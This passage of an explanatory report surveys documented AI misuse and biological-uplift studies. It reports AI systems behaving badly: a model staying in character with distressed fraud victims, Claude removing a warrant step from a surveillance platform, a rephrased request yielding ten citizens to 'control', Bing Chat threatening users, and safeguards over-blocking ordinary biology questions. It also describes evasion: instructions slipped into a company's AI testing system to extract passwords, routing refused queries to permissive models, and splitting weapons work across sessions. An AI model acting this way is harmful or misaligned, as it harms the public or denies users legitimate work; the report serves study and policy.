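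The researchers removed technical skill from the risk score before comparing the two. The correlation was weak (0.28), with differences in skill accounting for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of methods a user tried predicted risk no better (0.27). The strongest sign of a risky user was asking for help to move from one computer to others inside a network. Only 54 users did this, and they averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group.

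The weak link between skill and danger fits the 2018 prediction that AI would let more people carry out a given attack. But the study covers only people whom Anthropic caught. If the most skilled attackers are also the best at hiding, the study misses people who are both skilled and dangerous, and the true link could be stronger.

### Fraud

A studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human, and users paid to keep talking. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media to convince suspicious users that the app was genuine.

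The personas sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. If a hired writer could manage 1,000 a day, the studio would have needed about 170 of them. The labour saved is one measure of the uplift, but Anthropic gives no figure for the money that users lost. Such fraud is also hard for a model to refuse. Here, each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and the model could not see the payments or the deception. In a few of the sampled exchanges, users disclosed serious illness or distress, and the model noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

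In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to scammers in the Cambodian city of Poipet who used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with convincing AI-generated imitations of senior staff.

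Official statistics show that online crime is growing, but they give little evidence that AI started the growth. The annual reports of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center put Americans' reported losses at $4.2 billion in 2020, $10.3 billion in 2022 and $16.6 billion in 2024. Losses more than doubled in the two years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and rose by about 60% in the two years after. This comparison ends before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so it does not rule out a large effect since then. Victims also seldom know whether a person or a model wrote the messages, so counts of "AI-related" complaints will tend to miss the most successful scams.

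### Sexual deepfakes

AI's contribution to sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people, is much easier to identify because the model makes the harmful image or video itself. A convincing fake used to take skill and hours of editing, but now a teenager can make one of a classmate from an ordinary photograph.

The evidence here also depends less on AI companies. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People*, a survey published in 2025 by the American child protection charity Thorn, found that about one in eight teenagers personally knew someone who had been a target of fake nude images, and one in 17 had been a target themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it taken down, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. This count depends partly on where analysts look,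 but a change in where they looked could hardly explain a more than 250-fold rise. Usable video generators had only recently become widely available.

### Influence campaigns

AI has made propaganda much cheaper to produce, but finding an audience is still hard. Analysts often measure success with the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six. In one of Anthropic's nine cases, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The agency took different political sides in different countries, apparently depending on who was paying. More than 250 fake accounts on X commented on the articles. Few real people seem to have read the articles, and Anthropic put the operation in Category Two.

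A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had more success with fewer resources. The operator used Claude to write pro-Russian material for a local radio station, which broadcast it every day. The operation reached Category Four because the station already had a transmitter and could reach an audience without Claude.

The same doubt applies to a more successful campaign, a Russian operation in Latin America built around a bogus research centre. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes it alongside an Iranian network of fake journalists. OpenAI placed the Russian operation in Category Five, the highest level of any operation it had disrupted. Yet its members used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian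 and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was original research by local staff, who apparently did not know they worked for Russians. The operators did use ChatGPT to help fake leaked documents. But their claims of success come partly from the reports they wrote to their superiors, in which they had a reason to exaggerate.

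Other operations that OpenAI has exposed were smaller or had an unknown effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank that published misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. It reached relatively few people. In June the company banned accounts, probably Chinese, that posted comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* presents this as the manipulation of a legitimate debate. OpenAI needs the data centres, so it has a large stake in that debate, and the fake comments are not evidence against real critics.

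### Surveillance

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to help authoritarian states use the data they already collected, and several of Anthropic's cases fit that expectation closely. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once needed many teams of analysts, but a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. The subjects included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

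Other officials used AI to build the surveillance system itself. In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service had Claude do most of the engineering for a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and can produce a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the step that required a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform runs on local computers with a local model, so the ban stopped further design work but not the surveillance.

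The consultant was only a user of Claude, whom the company could ban. But the intelligence service controls the finished platform, so the company can't stop the service from using it.

Claude's refusals helped only some of the time. Claude declined to process a report for one Chinese user who was tracking potential troublemakers. The user then rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control".

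### Conventional weapons

Anthropic describes six cases of work on conventional weapons, or on buying parts and gathering intelligence for them. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, splitting the work across many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. The group test-fired a rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon, but it had already built a set of simulation tools that works without Claude.

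In Russia, a small team, probably freelance, worked on a swarm of exploding drones. The onboard software could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. The team tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Another Russian user wanted help buying foreign goods despite European trade controls. Each request was for something mundane, such as a price quote or a tender document, which made the pattern hard to spot.

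These cases fit only a broad definition of misuse. One of the Chinese users was drafting plans for a system to protect ships from torpedoes, and most countries consider it legitimate to defend their own navy. Anthropic counts the work as misuse because its rules forbid customers to design weapons and bar users in China. The users on its list of weapons cases all broke the company's rules, but some of them may not have done anything wrong.

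### Attacks on the victim's own AI

In most of these cases the attackers supplied the AI themselves, but one Russian-speaking criminal exploited the AI system of a victim, a company that sells AI services. Anthropic reports that the criminal slipped malicious instructions into the company's automated testing system and got it to reveal the passwords it held, including keys for using several developers' models. The criminal used the stolen keys to run further attacks, and tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in about four days.

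AI was the victim's weak point, and the attacker also used AI to help carry out the attack. It is hard to say how much either mattered. The same criminal had broken into hotel booking and financial platforms before targeting AI companies, and might have found another way in.

Suppose that thieves hijack a company's AI tool in this way and steal $100 million. A tally of AI-enabled crime should include all of it if the thieves could not have succeeded without the tool, but AI made little difference to the loss if they would have got in another way. Nobody can rerun the theft without the tool to find out, so two careful analysts could arrive at totals $100 million apart.

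### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check very few of these cases because the companies hold the conversation records, choose which cases to publish and withhold many details, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting victims. Publishing these reports also benefits the companies, since it shows regulators that they are vigilant and advertises how capable their products are. But Anthropic's account includes several failures that a purely promotional document would have left out, such as the dating personas and the ten named citizens.

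Some cases have independent support. Microsoft published its own findings on a method that the suspected Russian spies used against hotel guests. The radio case began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian operations in Africa, and a case in Kenya began with a tip from OpenAI. Operators also sometimes revealed who they were. Three Iranian state-aligned operations used foreign phone numbers as cover, but their members told Claude where they worked. Other claims come only from the attackers. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia had a dashboard showing millions of views, which Anthropic says it cannot verify.

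Each company sees only what happens on its own service, which is usually only part of the misuse. Anthropic can see someone planning a propaganda campaign, but not what happens once the campaign is live. Nobody can monitor people who run open-weight models on their own machines in the same way. Published cases therefore probably leave out many real ones, and those that are published are more striking than average.

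For these reasons, a growing number of cases does not by itself show that AI has made crime worse overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found it uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks. The report came out in February, before most of the intrusions described above became public. Those intrusions make an increase more likely, but none of the company reports measures attacks across a whole economy, so the size of any increase remains unknown.

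### The forecasts of 2018

Brundage and colleagues were right about the direction of most changes, though several of the largest came after their five-year period had ended.

| Forecast in 2018 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI makes tailored deception cheap | Correct, as the dating apps show. The effect on total fraud losses is unclear. |
| AI automates hacking | Correct but late. The main documented cases date from 2025 and 2026. |
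| States can use more of the surveillance data they collect | Correct, with cases in China, Iran and Mali. |
| Automated propaganda and faked video influence politics | Partly correct. Production is cheap, but most exposed campaigns reached few people. Faked images have also done much sexual harm. |
| Attackers use AI to control drones and other machines | Partly correct. Anthropic found development and testing, but no finished weapon in use. |
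| Attackers exploit weaknesses in AI systems | Correct. A criminal tricked an AI company's testing system into handing over its passwords. |
| Attacks become harder to trace | Mixed. Google could not name the group behind the automated attack, but careless operators identified themselves to Claude. |

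## Does AI help people make biological weapons, and how is that tested?

Researchers run experiments to estimate how much AI would help someone carry out a biological attack, because past attacks are too few to reveal a trend and the next one could start an epidemic. Investigators can study AI-assisted fraud through real cases, since criminals commit thousands of frauds every day, but biological attacks are extremely rare. In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, released anthrax in Tokyo and apparently harmed nobody. In 2001 letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States.

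Whether AI helps people make biological weapons depends on who the attacker is. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, its public account of the September 2026 model's abilities and safeguards, sets two thresholds. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

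### Question sets and expert judgement

The cheapest test is a set of written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks how to solve practical laboratory problems and includes images. Experts average 22%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Anthropic's red team reported that Claude went from below to comfortably above world-class experts on this test within a year. On the UK AI Security Institute's own open-ended biology questions, models first beat biologists with doctorates in 2024 and were up to 60% ahead by late 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

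Developers can run the same set of questions on every new model. For some years the results were reassuring, because a model that knew less virology than virologists probably could not help an attacker much. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that this argument fails once models outscore the experts. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because answering a question about an experiment is much easier than doing the experiment.

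Another problem is that the scoring of some automated tests may not reflect how biology works. One test checks whether a model can design DNA that gets past the security screening at companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic plans to retire this test because it doubts that a high score means the design would work.

In expert red teaming, specialists try to plan an attack with a version of the model trained not to refuse, then judge how much it helped. Anthropic's specialists rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights worthy of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4. Of three chemists, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0, so choosing different experts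 could easily have changed the result.

The specialists also said that the model proposed optimistic plans, overstated what those plans could achieve and sometimes gave figures that were guesses. It readily corrected itself when challenged, but users needed to know the subject to recognize what to challenge. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the higher threshold.

A defensive task can test the same kind of expertise. Anthropic gave five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their plans scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell them apart from the other three. With only five teams, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a capable model can help a trained biologist work outside their field.

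### Planning trials

Red teaming has no comparison group, so nobody can tell how well the same people would have done without the model. Planning trials add one by giving some participants a model and the internet, and others only the internet. Judges then score what each group writes.

Early trials found little evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons. In 2024 the research organisation RAND had small teams plan a biological attack, and access to a chatbot made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. That year OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. These studies established the method, but the models they tested are now far out of date.

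Company trials in 2025 and 2026 found larger effects. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to plan how to obtain a biological weapon. Those who had Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet, though the groups were small. In a later trial with PhD-level biologists, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled scores on a task about reconstructing a virus.

In 2026 Anthropic ran two trials for its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. In the virology trial, people using Mythos Preview as an agent scored 0.68 on average, again about 2.5 times the comparison group's 0.27, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card. These ratios compare scores for written plans, though, and a plan with twice the score is not twice as likely to work, because a single fatal error will make it fail.

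AI can help novices even more with biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports results from eight sets of these tasks. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy worked on the written questions, and 47 with a scientific or technical background worked on the programming tasks. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

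The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. The institute also tried some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check its scoring, which makes the result more convincing than one based only on judges' opinions.

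### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with practical work. They recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, four hours a day. Earlier laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants.

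Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices. All participants received the same four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to a group.

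Nobody taught the participants how to do the experiments. They received a goal for each task and a list of materials, some irrelevant, and could try as often as they liked. The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing, to assemble pieces of DNA, and to produce a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Together these tasks stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, so they could not later replace it with one that gave a more striking result.

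Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the estimate of AI's effect is imprecise, with a 95% interval that runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of around 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would fail to detect a true doubling of the odds nearly two-thirds of the time.

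Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it still makes a fivefold gain for novices with those models look very unlikely.

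### Why good answers did not produce good experiments

The result surprised most specialists. Before it was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The virologists' median was 40%, eight times the real figure.

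One explanation is that the expert who writes a test question has already done much of a novice's work by identifying the problem and describing it in the right technical terms. A novice may see only that the cells have died. Novices also find it harder to recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

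Small errors also add up in a long procedure. If a model is right 90% of the time and a task involves 20 separate decisions, the model will get all of them right only about 12% of the time. An experienced biologist can often work out which decision was wrong and repeat that step, while a beginner may have to start again.

Some of the difficulty lies in hands-on skills that people usually learn by watching someone else. Participants had to keep their samples free of contamination and judge by sight whether cells were healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, the people with AI came to think it less useful, while the people without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

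The participants might also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though the models could analyse images. But those who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. UK AISI, by contrast, reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The extra use may not have caused the success, because people who get further in an experiment have more to ask about. AISI also does not say how novices fared without AI, so the reported results do not measure uplift.

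Models have improved greatly since the Boston trial ended in August 2025, and plans made with their help have improved too. The virology plans people wrote with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, and those written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. Fewer wrong answers should help novices most, since they are the least able to spot errors. But nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models, so it is unknown how much of the improvement in written plans would carry over to laboratory work.

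METR, whose staff helped run the Boston trial, wants such trials run about twice a year. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR considers skilled staff harder to find than money, since writing a large set of test questions can cost as much as a trial. Companies also have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory.

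### Adding safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse, including classifiers. Its tests could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though Anthropic had not established that it was. In July OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

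A trial can be too imprecise to show whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a company decides that a threefold uplift for novices would be unacceptable, and its trial estimates a twofold uplift, with an interval from 0.8 to 5. The model might be useless to an attacker, or it might be well over the limit. The company then has to decide whether to treat the model as safe until proven otherwise. The news site gentic.news argues that rules triggered by proof of a dangerous capability are biased towards concluding that a model has not crossed the line, because the capability is so hard to measure. It suggests adding intermediate warning levels that would require caution earlier.

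The companies chose caution partly because unnecessary safeguards frustrate biologists and their students, while missing safeguards could contribute to an epidemic. Safeguards also take months to build and refine, so a company that waited for a laboratory trial to show serious uplift would have to either withdraw the dangerous model or keep selling it while building them. METR thinks a few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten its safeguards later. Developers of open-weight models don't have that option, because nobody can recall the copies.

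The precaution has had greater drawbacks with Anthropic's recent models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. An update in August reduced these diversions by about 85%, mostly for everyday questions about health and education. Fable 5 still could not be used for professional drug development, one of its most valuable potential uses.

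Anthropic's explanations for these safeguards are not entirely consistent. In August it wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". A month later, it wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the more recent Mythos 5.1 crossed even the lower threshold, but that it was treating the model as though it did. The second statement fits the published evidence better. Outside groups such as SecureBio and Dyno Therapeutics helped develop many of the tests, but Anthropic decides which ones to run and interprets the results. It has no obvious commercial reason to block biologists who are paying customers, but outsiders would have more reason to trust its conclusions if independent assessors could see the full evidence.

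### Five research cases from 2026

Experiments cannot show whether anybody is trying to use AI for biological weapons, so Anthropic looked at how people used its models. Its September 2026 threat report describes five research projects that could support weapons development but also have legitimate uses, such as designing vaccines or painkillers.

The case with the most elaborate evasion began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter a mosquito-borne virus at a military research institute, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave covert access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. When Claude was likely to refuse a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned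 the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers limited this work to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that Claude had provided mostly clerical help. In about an hour, a third user had the much stronger Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, but knowing which genes make a virus weaker can also help someone make one stronger.

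The remaining two projects involved toxins. One researcher built a collection of venom compounds and a system for designing new ones, with the stated aim of finding medicines. The other redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The classifiers let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed them mainly to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

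None of these cases is proven misuse. Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. Vicens and Baptista (2026) were less careful in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, writing that the company had broken up attempts to develop biological weapons with Claude. Still, scientists who mean no harm can contribute to weapons work. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, believed that they were doing basic or defensive work.

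Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. The company says the cases are evidence of state-linked researchers routinely evading its controls to get help with dual-use work, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". This reading is reasonable, because the cases show that such researchers will go to considerable trouble to use frontier models, but not how much the models helped. Nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved without Claude.

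### The dispute over how much AI matters

Sceptics can point out that the Boston trial made the task easier than it would be for a real attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and split the work into separate tasks. Participants didn't have to buy anything suspicious, hide the work or turn a virus into a weapon, yet about 19 in 20 failed to finish the core tasks. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and money, and its attempts at biological weapons also failed. Very few people want to cause an epidemic, partly because it could kill them and everyone they care about.

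The sceptics' case is strong for novices using the models of mid-2025, but weaker for people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They may also already have access to a laboratory. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at an American army laboratory, who needed no help with practical skills or materials. No large published trial has measured how much AI helps trained people with laboratory work. METR expects such trials to be harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

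States are another exception, since they can hire experts and buy equipment. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which says several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Their scientists would already know the basic techniques, but AI could save them time or fill a gap in a neighbouring field, which is roughly the help that Anthropic's biologists credited to Mythos 5.1.

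Even if very few people want to cause an epidemic, the risk can be serious because one success could be enough. Suppose that one person in ten million would try to start an epidemic if they could. If 10,000 people have the skill, there is about a one in 1,000 chance that any of them would try. If AI gives ten million people the skill, the expected number who would try rises to one. Companies test novices because of this risk, although the Boston trial suggests that the models of 2025 were far from giving that many people the skill.

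Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to estimate the chance of an outbreak in 2028 that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast before they saw the trial's results was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. After learning the results, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only slightly, to 0.2%, although the results had surprised most of them.

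The forecasters also said that if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. They did not expect such a result soon; their median forecast for novices with AI was a 7% success rate in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

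## Why should policymakers and researchers work together on misuse?

The main argument for cooperation between policymakers and technical researchers is that each may know things the other doesn't. In the five biological research cases of 2026, Anthropic could read what scientists asked Claude but could not tell how they meant to use the answers. A government might have known more about the institutes behind the requests, and an independent virologist might have judged the experiments better.

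### Two problems that feed each other

Participants at the Oxford workshop behind *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* worried that policymakers without deep technical understanding would write poor rules. They also worried that researchers would avoid the subject of misuse for fear of damaging their field's reputation, reducing its funding or prompting premature regulation. Brundage and colleagues call these problems self-reinforcing. If researchers stay away, officials write rules without them, and each poor rule convinces more researchers that they were right to fear regulation.

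Brundage and colleagues warn against repeating past attempts to control encryption and network security tools through export rules such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to their list of controlled goods, partly to keep spyware from repressive governments. Security researchers protested that the wording also covered tools and information they sent abroad to get flaws fixed, and in 2017 the members narrowed it. Like encryption, AI runs on general-purpose hardware, has many legitimate uses and can protect people as well as harm them, so officials could easily make the same mistake with it.

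### The four recommendations

The first recommendation from Brundage and colleagues is that policymakers work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate misuse, so that policy fits how the technology works. Under this recommendation, policymakers must also avoid measures that impede research unless those measures are likely to bring commensurate benefits. A rule that slows some research may still prevent enough harm to be worth it, so researchers do not get a veto. But officials must find out how much a rule would hinder research, which they can hardly do without asking the people it would affect.

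The second recommendation is that AI researchers and engineers take dual use seriously when they choose what to work on, and warn the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application. Suppose a team is about to build software that can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. Before starting, the team would ask who might abuse the software, and whether a different project, such as detecting copied voices, would do more good. If the team went ahead, it would warn banks that identify customers by voice before publishing anything.

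Third, the AI field should borrow from fields with more mature methods for handling dual-use problems, especially computer security. The workshop's participants thought red teaming was clearly worth adopting.

Finally, the discussion should include people besides policymakers and researchers, such as civil society groups, national security specialists, businesses that use AI, ethicists and the general public. Brundage and colleagues note that governments and powerful companies will also have many of these tools and could use them for good or harm. For example, whether a city should put face recognition on its street cameras is only partly a technical question, and engineers and officials have no special authority to answer it for the people being watched.

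### Who knows what

AI developers know things about their models that outsiders usually do not, including, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests. Developers also have internal models more capable than the public ones, and can see what their customers ask for. But they largely choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, threatened some of its users. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain that Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on it, so other researchers could not learn from the choices that led to it.

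Governments have secret intelligence, such as which foreign laboratories an army funds. They can also search premises, demand records, prosecute people and change the law, while a company can do little more than report a suspicious customer and close their account. However, some public institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to follow AI research, and major laws usually take years to pass, while the best models improve from month to month.

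Independent researchers can check the claims of developers and policymakers without a commercial stake in the answer, but they have the least access. Developing a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. No university can afford to train another copy of a model to check the developer's account of it.

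### A suspicious virus project

Suppose a company's classifier flags a biologist at a foreign institute who has spent three weeks asking how an animal virus might adapt to human cells. The biologist could be designing a vaccine or contributing, perhaps unknowingly, to a weapons programme. The company can read every message, but the messages might look much the same either way.

Governments can determine whether the work is lawful, since they can check permits and may know who funds the institute. Virologists are better placed to say whether it is dangerous, because they can judge whether the experiments make sense for a vaccine and whether the model provided anything that a textbook would not. If the work is lawful but dangerous, closing the account may only send the biologist to another company's model, so policymakers will have to consider changing the rules.

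Suppose, for illustration, that the company flags 1,000 such projects a year, of which five are dangerous. Banning every customer would stop 995 harmless projects. If virologists can clear nine in ten of the harmless projects from written summaries, about 100 are left alongside the five dangerous ones. If officials can then clear nine in ten of the remaining harmless ones, about ten are left. Together, the two reviews raise the chance that any remaining project is dangerous from 0.5% to about 33%, and leave investigators with only 15 projects to examine closely. This assumes that nobody clears a dangerous project by mistake and that the officials' information is new. Asking the company to reread the same messages would achieve much less.

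Officials also have to share what they learn with the company, or its classifier will keep flagging the same harmless work. They may be unable to reveal how they know something, but they can often say whether to restrict an account. Part of this exchange already exists, since Anthropic shared intelligence from its 2026 cases with authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate. The exchange would intrude on the privacy of innocent people, who make up most of those whose work officials would examine. A company could limit this intrusion by withholding names until officials have a specific reason to ask for them.

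### Earlier attempts in software and biology

Brundage and colleagues give two examples of experts who met to confront the risks of a new technology. In October 1968 more than 50 specialists from 11 countries gathered in Garmisch, Germany, for a conference sponsored by NATO's Science Committee. They discussed why large software projects so often ran late and produced unreliable programs. Naur and Randell wrote parts of their conference report, *Software Engineering* (1969), for politicians and civil servants, hoping these might "enlighten and warn policy makers at all levels".

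The conference probably deserves less credit than Brundage and colleagues give it for creating consensus about the risks of software and sketching practices that are now mainstream. Naur and Randell deliberately left major disagreements open and did not try to find a majority view. In *Dijkstra's Crisis*, the historian Haigh (2010) found that 28 of the 53 full participants had contributed to the programming language Algol or to languages inspired by it, and that nobody responsible for ordinary business programming attended. Hellige (2006) argues that the organisers greatly exaggerated the "software crisis" while offering recipes for solving it. According to *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, a participant's retrospective, some large custom-built systems still have much the same problems.

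The conference helped establish software engineering as a field, but it also shows how much the choice of participants can shape an expert meeting. Another weakness of the conference as a model for work on misuse is that the specialists at Garmisch faced no adversary, since the makers and users of software both wanted it to work.

The other example is recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked other scientists to pause certain experiments. The following February about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. The meeting also prompted research into biological containment, such as the use of bacteria that could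 not survive outside a laboratory. Asilomar is encouraging for researchers who fear that discussing dangers will get their field banned, because the biologists who warned of the risks soon returned to their work.

But Asilomar dealt with accidents, and its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was meanwhile building up Biopreparat, which no voluntary pause in the West could restrain. The National Institutes of Health could also make its guidelines a condition of the grants that most American biologists depended on, whereas frontier AI companies have their own money and face rivals who would gain if they paused.

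Coordinated disclosure of software flaws is a closer precedent, because its participants assume that somebody will try to attack. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix, often 90 days, before publishing. The deadline gives the maker a reason to act. Because of this practice, companies now routinely accept help from strangers, and some pay for it.

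AI models are harder to fix than ordinary programs, and Brundage and colleagues ask what the equivalent of a patch would be. A developer can train a model to refuse one harmful request, but a rephrased version may still get through, and the extra training may make the model less useful. Nobody can patch open-weight copies that people have already downloaded, and nobody can patch the human body against a new toxin.

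### Could companies steer the rules?

Cooperation might give AI companies too much influence over the rules that govern them. In regulatory capture, an industry comes to dominate the bodies that are supposed to oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that capture is most likely where innovation is fast, regulators know much less than the industry, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions. Capture can happen without corruption, because an official who learns about a risk mainly from a company's experts may come to see it as they do.

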